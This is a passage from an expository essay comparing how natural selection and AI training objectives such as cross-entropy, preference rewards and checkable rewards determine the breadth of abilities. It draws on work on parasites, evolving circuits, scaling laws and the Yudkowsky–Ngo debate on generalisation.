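With these numbers, the all-rounder does better only if more than 77 per cent of the animals meet the hawk. Even a deadly danger can have little influence on what evolves if it is rare enough.

Karpathy's case is stronger because rare dangers add up over a lifetime and because opponents evolve. If a hawk has a 5 per cent chance of turning up near an animal on any day, it has a 79 per cent chance of turning up at least once within a month. Predators or parasites that exploit a weakness in a species may become common, and most of the species then has to face a task that hardly mattered before.

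But many failures are not fatal. A finch that cannot open one kind of seed can look for another. A reed warbler that fails to recognise a cuckoo chick loses a brood but may live to breed again. So it is an exaggeration to say that failing at any task means death, though a reasonable one for tasks that nearly every member of a species faces and that leave no second chance.

### Specialists and lost abilities

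A niche can also remove tasks. Tapeworms live in the guts of other animals and absorb food the host has already broken down. They can no longer digest food in a gut of their own, according to *What helminth genomes have taught us about parasite evolution*, and flukes and tapeworms have both lost many of the enzymes other animals use to make fats and amino acids. *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines* describes similar losses in other groups. Many parasitic plants can no longer photosynthesise. The single-celled parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum* cannot make the building blocks of DNA from scratch. Some microsporidians, which live inside the cells of animals, have kept only two of 21 genes for glycolysis, the standard way of getting energy from sugar.

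The usual explanation, given in *Genome evolution in trypanosomatid parasites*, is that organisms lose abilities once selection no longer maintains them. Mutations damage every gene from time to time. If the host supplies cholesterol, a tapeworm with a broken gene for making it has as many descendants as one with a working gene, so nothing stops the broken gene from spreading. Biologists once called parasites degenerate because they had lost abilities, but most no longer use the word.

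Parasites can gain abilities as well as lose them. *Giardia*, a gut parasite, descends from ancestors with larger genomes and a richer set of genes. But *The draft genome of Kipferlia bialata reveals reductive genome evolution in fornicate parasites* reports that *Giardia*'s lineage developed more complex surface proteins as its genome shrank, possibly because they helped it evade the host's immune system. Some parasites also lose less than expected. *A Lack of Parasitic Reduction in the Obligate Parasitic Green Alga Helicosporidium* (Pombert, Blouin and colleagues, 2014) describes an alga that now lives only as a parasite of animals but lacks the usual reduction.

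*Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards* summarises experiments in which viruses, bacteria, algae and insects evolved into generalists in variable environments and specialists in constant ones. This is what we would expect if fitness requires an organism to cope only with the conditions in its environment.

Generalists are at a disadvantage even where improving one ability does not weaken another, because they adapt more slowly to each task than a specialist would. *The Evolutionary and Molecular Features of Broad Host-Range Necrotrophy in Plant Pathogenic Fungi* gives a formula for this in fungi that kill plants and feed on the dead tissue. If a new gene variant has an advantage s on one host plant, and the fungus meets that host with probability p, the variant's chance of taking over the population is 2ps. For a specialist,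 p is 1. With s = 0.05, the variant has a 10 per cent chance of taking over in a specialist, but only a 2 per cent chance in a generalist that meets the host a fifth of the time.

*The problem of mediocre generalists* describes the same difficulty with harmful mutations. If each generation meets only one environment, selection cannot remove a mutation that is harmful only in a different one. So a generalist could start out as good as the specialist in every environment and then slowly get worse. In the formula for the fungi, p weights each task by how often it comes up, whereas in AI training developers set that weight when they choose the data.

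Breadth may have longer-term advantages that these arguments don't cover. *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* compares 710 generalist microbes with 545 specialists on a family tree and estimates that the generalists split into new species 19 times as fast. The estimate comes from a statistical model in which lineages can switch between being generalists and specialists, and it held up when the researchers altered the tree. But a lineage can split often without its members having more descendants than their rivals.

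So fitness requires many abilities in some organisms and far fewer in others. But few organisms, if any, have only one task. Even a tapeworm has to attach itself to a gut, absorb food, resist an immune system and get its eggs into a new host, which is more than an image classifier has to do.

### Evolution under changing goals

In nature, environments differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of variety itself. Computer simulations make this easier. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved small electronic circuits, each encoded as a string of bits that served as its genome. The circuits were made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each circuit had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right answer. The first goal was

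(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In some runs the goal never changed. In others it switched every 20 generations to a related goal, for instance one in which EQ, which is true if both inputs are the same, replaced one of the XORs. The simulations ran for 100,000 generations. This replacement reverses the correct answer for 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit that was perfect for the old goal gets only half marks on the new one.

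The circuits that evolved under the fixed goal worked well but had no clear division into parts. Those that evolved under the changing goals became modular, with one part handling x and y, another handling w and z, and a third combining the results. Within a few thousand generations, the populations under changing goals could adapt to each switch with only one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits from the fixed-goal runs took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new goal and needed about five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into a cloverleaf or variants of it.

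The modular circuits could do this because their genomes retained traces of past goals. In one circuit, two positions in the genome worked as switches, and changing one of them turned an XOR into an EQ without changing the rest of the circuit. Evolving under varied goals also helped the circuits adapt quickly to some new goals, as long as these used the same arrangement of parts. When Parter and colleagues set a goal at random, however, the modular circuits adapted as slowly as the fixed-goal ones, or even more slowly.

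Each of these circuits computes one function at a time and fails half the test when the goal switches, so none of them is good at many tasks. Their descendants recover quickly, so breadth is a property of the lineage. By contrast, when people say that a language model has broad abilities, they usually mean that one model can handle many tasks with its parameters unchanged.

Changing goals can also make evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations that a random population needed to reach a given goal. Although populations whose goals kept changing in this modular way spent much of their time on other goals, they could reach the final goal far sooner than populations that pursued it throughout. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later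 reproduced the speed-up in a model simple enough to solve with equations, so it does not depend on features specific to circuits or RNA.

The result depends on the goals having shared parts, which the researchers built in. Parter and colleagues argue that nature does much the same, since animals in a new environment still have to digest food, escape predators and reproduce, only in different ways and combinations. Consistent with this, bacteria that live in changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones. But modular gene networks also control some traits whose demands hardly change, such as the division of an insect's body into segments, and changing goals cannot easily explain these networks.

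### Generalising beyond past environments

An organism can also have broader abilities than its past environments required. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) gives the example of a nervous system that recognises snakes. It might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or what snakes have in common. Where rattlesnakes are the only snakes, both versions are equally fit until another kind arrives.

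Frank applies recent work on machine learning to this problem. He treats the network of genes that switch one another on and off as a circuit that receives signals and produces responses. The strengths and thresholds of its connections are the parameters, past environments are the training data, and new environments are the test. In large neural networks, researchers have found a pattern called double descent. As they add parameters, the error on new data falls, then rises to a peak when the model has about enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The second fall contradicts what statisticians once expected, which was that a system with too many parameters would memorise its training data, including accidental patterns, and do badly on new data.

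At the peak, essentially only one solution fits the data, and it has to fit accidental features of the data along with the real pattern. With far more parameters, many solutions fit equally well. The simple, smooth ones take up more of the space of possible parameters, so learning is more likely to find one, and simple solutions tend to hold in new cases. Spare parameters also let the system keep the accidental features separate from the real pattern, and they spread its remaining errors thinly across many directions instead of concentrating them in one.

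If selection works in the same way, more complex regulatory networks should generalise better. Frank predicts that yeast will generalise more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than single cells. He also expects old circuits to generalise better than recently evolved ones, because double descent can occur over the course of learning as well as with increasing size. On this view, the breadth of an organism's abilities depends on the size of its regulatory network as well as on its fitness in past environments.

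*How evolution learns to generalise* also treats evolution as a kind of learning, but puts more weight on limits. It argues that environmental noise and the burden of maintaining connections between genes can produce designs that adapt better to new conditions, much as a penalty on complexity can stop a statistical model from memorising its data. Frank accepts that such penalties work in statistics but thinks they are weaker in biology. The disagreement is partly about how much an extra connection reduces an organism's fitness, which biologists could measure.

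Frank's paper contains no new data, and his predictions will be hard to test. An experimenter could expose yeast and bacteria to conditions that none of their ancestors had met and compare how well they cope. But yeast cells differ from bacteria in many ways besides the size of their regulatory networks, and any of those differences could affect the result.

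## What does a training loss ask a model to do?

Developers choose an AI model's tasks and how to score them, whereas a finch's tasks depend on its island. Developers usually train a language model first with a loss for predicting text, and later with rewards based on human preferences and on answers that a computer can check. These three training signals and the loss for an image classifier all have short formulas, but they cover very different ranges of tasks.

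### Four training signals

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. Its cross-entropy loss for one picture is

L = −ln p(correct label)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.105. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. Training reduces the average over all the pictures.

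The logarithm comes from a standard way of fitting models to data, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains with a coin that lands heads 17 times out of 20. If the chance of heads is p, this result has a probability of 1140p¹⁷(1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 0.85, so the maximum likelihood method chooses that value. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If we drop the constant 1140 and divide by the 20 tosses, we get the average cross-entropy, which is 0.423 at p = 0.85 and 0.693 for a fair coin. The same loss, applied to a classifier's small range of tasks, is low when the classifier makes the whole set of correct labels probable.

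Next-word prediction uses the same measure. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the loss as

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

where T is the number of predictions and x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens so far. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its average loss is 0.80. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The task range is anything that people write about.

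To turn human preferences into a reward, developers first ask raters to choose between two answers, A and B. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score r. Its loss when a rater prefers A is −ln σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The reward model is thus another classifier, with two labels. The language model then trains on the reward

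R = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

for an answer y to a prompt x. Here π is the probability of the answer under the current model, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the start. Suppose an answer scores 2, β is 0.1, and training has made the answer 100 times as likely as it was. The penalty is 0.46, which leaves a reward of 1.54. Developers include it because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike the ones that raters compared.

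This formula is short, but r comes from a large network trained on thousands of human judgements, so the measure is much more complex than a classifier's. It can cover a very wide range of tasks, since people can compare two poems as easily as two recipes. How well their ratings reflect usefulness is a separate question.

For mathematics and code, the reward can simply be 1 if the answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers often let the model attempt each problem several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of five succeed, the average is 0.4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely because their reward is 0.6 above the average, and makes the failed attempts less likely because theirs is 0.4 below it. If all five fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

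*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes giving AI agents that search for information a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding relevant material. If all five answers are equally bad, the bonus still separates the attempts. One that made 0.8 of the possible progress, against an average of 0.4, scores 0.1 above the average. The bonus is small enough that a completely right answer always beats a completely wrong one. Even with such additions, this kind of reward works only where a computer can check the result, so it covers a narrower range of tasks than text prediction does.

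### How one loss can contain many tasks

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) made an influential argument that text prediction already includes most language tasks. The paper introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. At the time, developers usually collected a separate set of labelled examples for each task, which produced what the paper called narrow experts. The two most ambitious attempts to train one model on many tasks had combined 10 and 17 pairs of data set and objective. If a model needs hundreds or thousands of tasks before it can generalise to new ones, nobody could build enough of them by hand.

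A system with one task has to estimate p(output | input), but a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might need translating or summarising. A piece of text can contain the task, the input and the output, for example an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then its French version. Predicting the French version is the same as translating. The loss for translation is therefore the ordinary text loss, counted over only the tokens in the French version. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would also predict those tokens as well as possible.

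Ordinary web pages contain many such passages, although their writers did not mean them as exercises. For example, a news story may quote a politician in French and then translate the quote into English. Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million documents by following links that Reddit users had shared and other users had approved of. They expected a large enough model to learn to perform the tasks in these documents because doing so would help it predict the text.

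The argument is correct about a model with the lowest possible loss, but no real model reaches that loss. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the problem is then whether training can get close enough. In their early experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples.

Even a model with the lowest possible loss would not always do the task well. Suppose that 90 per cent of writers get a certain sum right and the rest all make the same mistake. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that is better at arithmetic, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and the common mistake 0.001, has an average loss of 0.69. The first model has the lower loss because it predicts more accurately what people write. Predicting the text and getting the sum right become the same aim only when the surrounding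 text shows whether the writer is careful.

### Why a rare task counts for so little

We can divide the text loss into kinds of prediction:

L = Σ pₖLₖ

Here pₖ is the share of tokens that depend on skill k, and Lₖ is the average loss on those tokens. With invented but plausible numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Kind of prediction | Share of tokens | Average loss | Contribution to the total |
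|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and common phrases | 80% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Facts | 15% | 4 | 0.6 |
| The next move in an argument | 4.99% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01% | 2.3 | 0.00023 |

Suppose a language model's total loss is 2.0 and its loss on arithmetic is 2.3, which is what it would get by guessing evenly among ten digits. Learning to do all the sums perfectly would reduce the total by about 0.01 per cent. Reducing its loss on grammar and common phrases by just 2 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.47, would reduce the total by a hundred times as much.

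The slope of the loss is also a weighted sum, so the arithmetic examples have only a small effect on each step of gradient descent. Similarly, a host plant that a fungus rarely meets has only a small effect on the fungus's evolution. The weights in the loss measure how often something appears in the text, which may have little to do with how much it matters. For example, a wrong dose in a medical note might be one token among millions.

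GPT-2 shows the effect. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025 per cent. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English, the language it had seen most. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English.

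According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model that needs T relevant tokens to learn a skill must train on at least T/p tokens in total, where p is the share of tokens relevant to that skill. If a skill takes 1,000 relevant tokens to learn and only one token in 10 million is relevant, the model needs 10 billion tokens. Repeating the same text doesn't help much with the rarest skills because, in the version of the theory in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repetition doesn't add skills that the text lacks.

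### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this decomposition to explain why the loss falls so smoothly as developers make models larger, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They assumed that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assumed that the frequencies follow a power law:

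pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where k is the quantum's rank, starting from the most common. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

L − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss of a model that has learned everything. For a family of language models called Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 as the models grew. If that figure is right, halving the avoidable loss takes more than 4,000 times as many quanta. The model also assumes that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so it would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters too.

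To show that the mechanism can work, they trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to report whether three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits had an odd or even sum, and a marker in the input identified the task. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, mostly with the most common tasks first, so the average loss fell smoothly.

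The evidence from real language was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the parameters of the smallest Pythia model, on the theory that tokens in one group depend on the same quantum. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most tokens, performance improved gradually across several model sizes, which would mean that each of these tokens depends on many quanta. They said their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns consists of separate quanta.

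Later experiments support the idea that a smooth average loss hides sudden steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays high, drops over a short period and then levels off. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell from how these drops were distributed over time. The models took longer to learn rare tokens and tokens that they could predict only from a long stretch of earlier text. They learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, and then reasoning and code. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to documents whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss on new text fell 11 per cent faster. Developers can therefore change the order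 and pace of learning by changing how much weight each document gets.

The main correction is that quanta are not independent. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models from four families on 91 small tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", which requires the "-ing" form and capital letters. Models usually learned the components before the combination. They also learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical orders). Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic near the end. The orders agreed when Liu and colleagues recorded the point at which each model first reached a fixed accuracy, but not when they measured each model against its own best result.

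In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) model the time a network takes to learn a skill as proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is needed and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, x⁸ may be much easier to learn once a network can square numbers, because it can then apply squaring three times. A skill needed a tenth as often as another is still learned first if it is more than ten times as easy. In artificial tasks of matched difficulty, the network learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When Minniti and colleagues made combined tasks much more frequent than the simpler tasks they built on, the network mostly learned the combined tasks first, apparently by learning them directly.

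How quickly a model learns rare skills also depends on the training method. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, where the skill's share of the slope equals its frequency. Methods such as Adam rescale the steps and can speed up the learning of rare skills.

Smooth scaling alone is not evidence for quanta. Cagnetta and colleagues predict how fast the loss falls with more data from two properties of language: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context, and how quickly the links between tokens weaken with distance. More text lets a model detect weaker and more distant links. Their predictions, which do not rely on a list of skills, matched the results for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. They also cite experiments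 in which the loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did.

How often a fact appears in the training text is a strong guide to whether a model learns it, but there are exceptions. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed on rare ones. However, *LMEnt* (2025) describes a model that, over a stretch of training, learned 8 per cent of the facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that appeared a thousand times or more. The 2023 model can't account for this forgetting, because it has no way for a quantum to be lost.

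### Cross-entropy compared with survival

Text prediction averages the logarithms of probabilities, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Radford and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, just as the chance of surviving several independent dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Text prediction therefore fits Karpathy's contrast between language models and animals less well than its weighted average suggests.

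The earlier example had a specialist that succeeded at three tasks with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and an all-rounder with 0.6 at each. If these are the probabilities that two models give to the right token in three equally common kinds of prediction, their cross-entropies are:

- Specialist: −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/3 = 0.84
- All-rounder: −ln 0.6 = 0.51

The all-rounder has the lower loss, although its average probability is lower (0.60 against 0.63). The ranking is the same as for animals that must survive all three dangers, because these losses are 0.081 and 0.216 expressed on a different scale. If the specialist's worst probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its average would only drop to 0.60, but its loss would rise to 2.37. The loss from one confident mistake has no upper limit, whereas the harm to an animal is limited to death.

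A weakness that matters only some of the time can therefore count for more under cross-entropy than under survival. The all-rounder animal did better only if more than 77 per cent of the animals met the hawk, whereas the all-rounder model does better if the third kind of prediction comes up at least 45 per cent as often as each of the others. So Karpathy's contrast is too strong for pretraining if it is a claim about averages. It is more accurate for very rare tasks, because a loss of 2.3 on one token in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the total.

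Cross-entropy loss is high when a model gives the right answer a very low probability, but only moderate when the right answer comes a close second. Suppose the question is how many times r occurs in "strawberry", and a model gives "2" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.45. Its loss on the right answer, "3", is only 0.80, but a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer will be wrong every time.

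When a model is rewarded for checkable answers, its expected reward is the share of problems it solves, so the specialist scores higher, at 0.63 against 0.60. The training signal is also weakest on the problems the model is worst at. With a success rate of 0.1 per attempt, all five attempts at a problem fail 59 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 0.001, all five fail 99.5 per cent of the time. An ability that is nearly absent after pretraining may therefore stay that way unless developers supply easier problems or reward partial progress.

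### Can a single number be broad enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can cover everything that intelligence involves. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is sufficient to produce perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and the other abilities that make up intelligence. It argues against giving each ability its own objective. McGill University course slides on the paper give object recognition as the usual objective for perception and next-word prediction as one for language, and say that researchers have had great difficulty combining the separate abilities.

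One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward might be how long it survives. Surviving for long takes good eyesight, a memory for food and some understanding of other squirrels, although nobody rewards these separately. The argument resembles the one about GPT-2, with a rich environment in place of varied text. It also depends on the same condition, because a squirrel in a cage with a full bowl could live just as long with few of these abilities.

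TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis was too vague to mean much, and that its supporters kept showing that reward was consistent with intelligence instead of offering specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, because one can usually invent a reward that fits a given behaviour afterwards. But the hypothesis also includes the claim that trial and error could produce general abilities in practice, which experiments can test.

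In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted much of the case for reward but rejected the idea that it should be a single number, or scalar. An agent usually has several aims that conflict. Silver and colleagues had suggested combining them into a weighted sum, but Vamplew and colleagues replied that such a sum can never select some good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 for each. If speed has a weight w and safety has 1 − w, the third plan always gets 0.4, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights will select the compromise, even if everyone wants it.

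This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but the product of the two scores is also a single number, and it favours the compromise by 0.16 to 0. Vamplew and colleagues' better example is strict priorities, such as avoiding any loss of safety, however small, before considering speed. In general, no single number can represent such an ordering. They also argue that an agent that keeps its aims separate can adapt almost at once when their importance changes, while an agent trained only on the total has to learn again. This affects how quickly a system can change tasks more than how many tasks its training covers.

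Vamplew and colleagues' account of animals gives some support to Silver and colleagues. They treat reproductive fitness as evolution's single objective, and stress that it produced organisms with many drives. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. If one measure led to all of this, training on a single measure could also produce a system with many aims. But fitness is less like a fixed reward than their description suggests, because it depends on an organism's rivals and surroundings.

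Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, does not accept text prediction as a "substantive goal". Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of his September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains that such a goal involves changing the external world. In the interview, Sutton said that large language models have no ground truth, because they do not predict what will happen in the world and then find out whether they were right. Patel replied that a model can predict a user's answer if asked to.

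Sutton is right that a model in pretraining cannot affect what comes next. The next token is already in the text, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own choices. But the text does supply a correct answer for every prediction, which is a kind of ground truth. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* criticises him for using several words in unusual senses, and "ground truth" may be one of them. His objection also applies less to later training, in which an agent may edit a program, run it and earn a reward only if it works. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

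Patel later argued, in a follow-up published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, that learning to imitate text is the same as learning from reward over a very short period, with each episode lasting one token. He is partly right. Suppose a model earns 1 for producing the token in the text and 0 for any other. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gives that token, whereas cross-entropy training maximises ln p. The slope of p is p times the slope of ln p, so both methods push the parameters in the same direction for that token, but the push from the reward is smaller by a factor of p, which makes it a thousand times weaker for a token with a probability of 0.001. Cross-entropy is therefore much better at teaching a model something it has hardly begun to learn. Patel's comparison doesn't answer Sutton's point about consequences, because in a one-token episode the model's choice has no later events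 to affect.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a much broader objective in 2007, as a definition of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives a limited total reward. V(π, μ) is the expected reward of an agent π in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Neither fitness nor any training signal covers such a wide range of tasks.

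Nobody can train a system on this measure directly, because no program can work out K for every environment, and K also depends on the programming language. The measure still has to weight environments, and it gives simple ones far more weight than complicated ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent could therefore fail completely at a particular complicated task with almost no effect on its score, just as a language model can fail at a rare kind of sum with almost no effect on its loss.

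## Does training on one narrow measure produce narrow abilities?

A simple training signal such as cross-entropy can cover a wide or a small range of tasks. If the range is small, we might expect the system to be good at those tasks and useless at everything else, as image classifiers are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has argued that strong optimisation on a few problems can instead produce broad abilities. In his view, natural selection strongly favoured human ancestors who were good at a few things, such as making tools and dealing with other people, and this produced a species that proves theorems and goes into space. Intensive training on a few tasks might likewise give an AI system abilities that its developers never aimed for.

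### The human example

A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, although selection never favoured human ancestors for doing so. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this comparison in If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* and attribute these feats to the versatility of the human mind. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes the same point about astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Human brains can do both, though they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" for either.

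Yudkowsky gave a reason for this in a written debate with Richard Ngo in September 2021. He thinks that people prove theorems with the same abilities they use to reason about chipped handaxes and other humans. The brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people design cars. He also argued that nobody could train a system to be very good at driving red cars without making it able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common.

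Skill with cars of one colour transfers easily to cars of another, since only the paint differs. Whether handaxes and theorems have nearly as much in common is disputed. The simulated circuits that evolved under changing goals adapted quickly to a new goal that used the same arrangement of parts, but had no advantage on goals set at random. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who don't know what theorem-proving requires will imagine that abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how human abilities work also tend to have the opposite bias and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind must both see and hear.

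The human example also has a difficulty. *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that evolution gave people a learning process instead of specific mental abilities. People who do category theory have usually trained for it by studying mathematics for years, even though their ancestors had no such training. On this view, the human counterpart of a trained model is an educated adult, whose abilities owe much to a wide range of practice.

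I think this objection weakens the example without removing it.

Natural selection produced humans who can do category theory, which their ancestors never encountered. But the range of tasks those ancestors faced was not especially narrow, since it included finding food, making tools and predicting the behaviour of rivals and allies. A wide range of tasks is not enough by itself, because many other animals face one too and none of them does mathematics.

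### Training task by task

In 2020 Ngo distinguished two ways to build a system that does well at many tasks. Developers can optimise it for each task separately, or build one that generalises from what it has already learned to handle new tasks with little or no specific training. He compared the task-by-task approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but still required people to design each appliance.

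Most AI systems up to that time, including image classifiers, fitted the task-by-task description. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after a day or so, as Yudkowsky notes in a list of arguments published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. But such systems did not become good at anything outside their games. In 2021, Ngo started from the observation that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had thought necessary.

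Ngo's examples of generalisation were GPT-2, which could translate a little, and GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Like the Go programs, both were trained to optimise a single number, but their tasks came from a large part of the web instead of one board game.

Eric Drexler defended the task-by-task approach in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report. He argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could together do nearly everything a general system could do. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI could automate that too, and the collection could keep growing without any single system having general abilities. He also thought this would be safer, because developers would have little to gain from building one powerful agent with goals of its own.

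Ngo expected this approach to work where data are plentiful, but he was sceptical that it would reach superhuman performance on a wide range of complex tasks. Nobody can practise being a chief executive millions of times, for example, so he thought an AI system would need skills learned elsewhere to run a company.

His doubts about Drexler's approach have mostly held up. Drexler later wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But developers still train for specific tasks. They now usually pretrain one general model, then train it extensively in particular fields, such as mathematics and programming. Drexler has pointed out that general abilities make this specialisation easier.

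In the 2021 debate, Ngo also imagined an AI system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps nothing else, or only a few sciences. The mathematical part of that forecast has come true, but the systems that now solve open problems also write software and hold conversations. Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. In an earlier dispute, he had argued that AI would generalise more than the economist Robin Hanson expected, since Hanson thought it would need separate training in many fields. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had generalised even more than he had argued. He also suspected that adding more layers alone would not produce a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI has since released models with that number, but it also trained them extensively with rewards, so they don't test his suspicion.

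The two men also disagreed about how well skills learned on short tasks would carry over to longer ones. Ngo suggested that an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nothing in its training had required long-term memory. Yudkowsky cited a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then worked on sequences of about 4,000. Ngo said he was not surprised by a tenfold increase but would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

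### Prediction loss and ability

The most direct evidence that one measure can accompany many abilities comes from OpenAI's record of its own pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive models predicted text they had not trained on. He measures this by log-perplexity, another name for average cross-entropy.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Below 0.8, models developed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. If these figures use natural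 logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model that scored 0.76.

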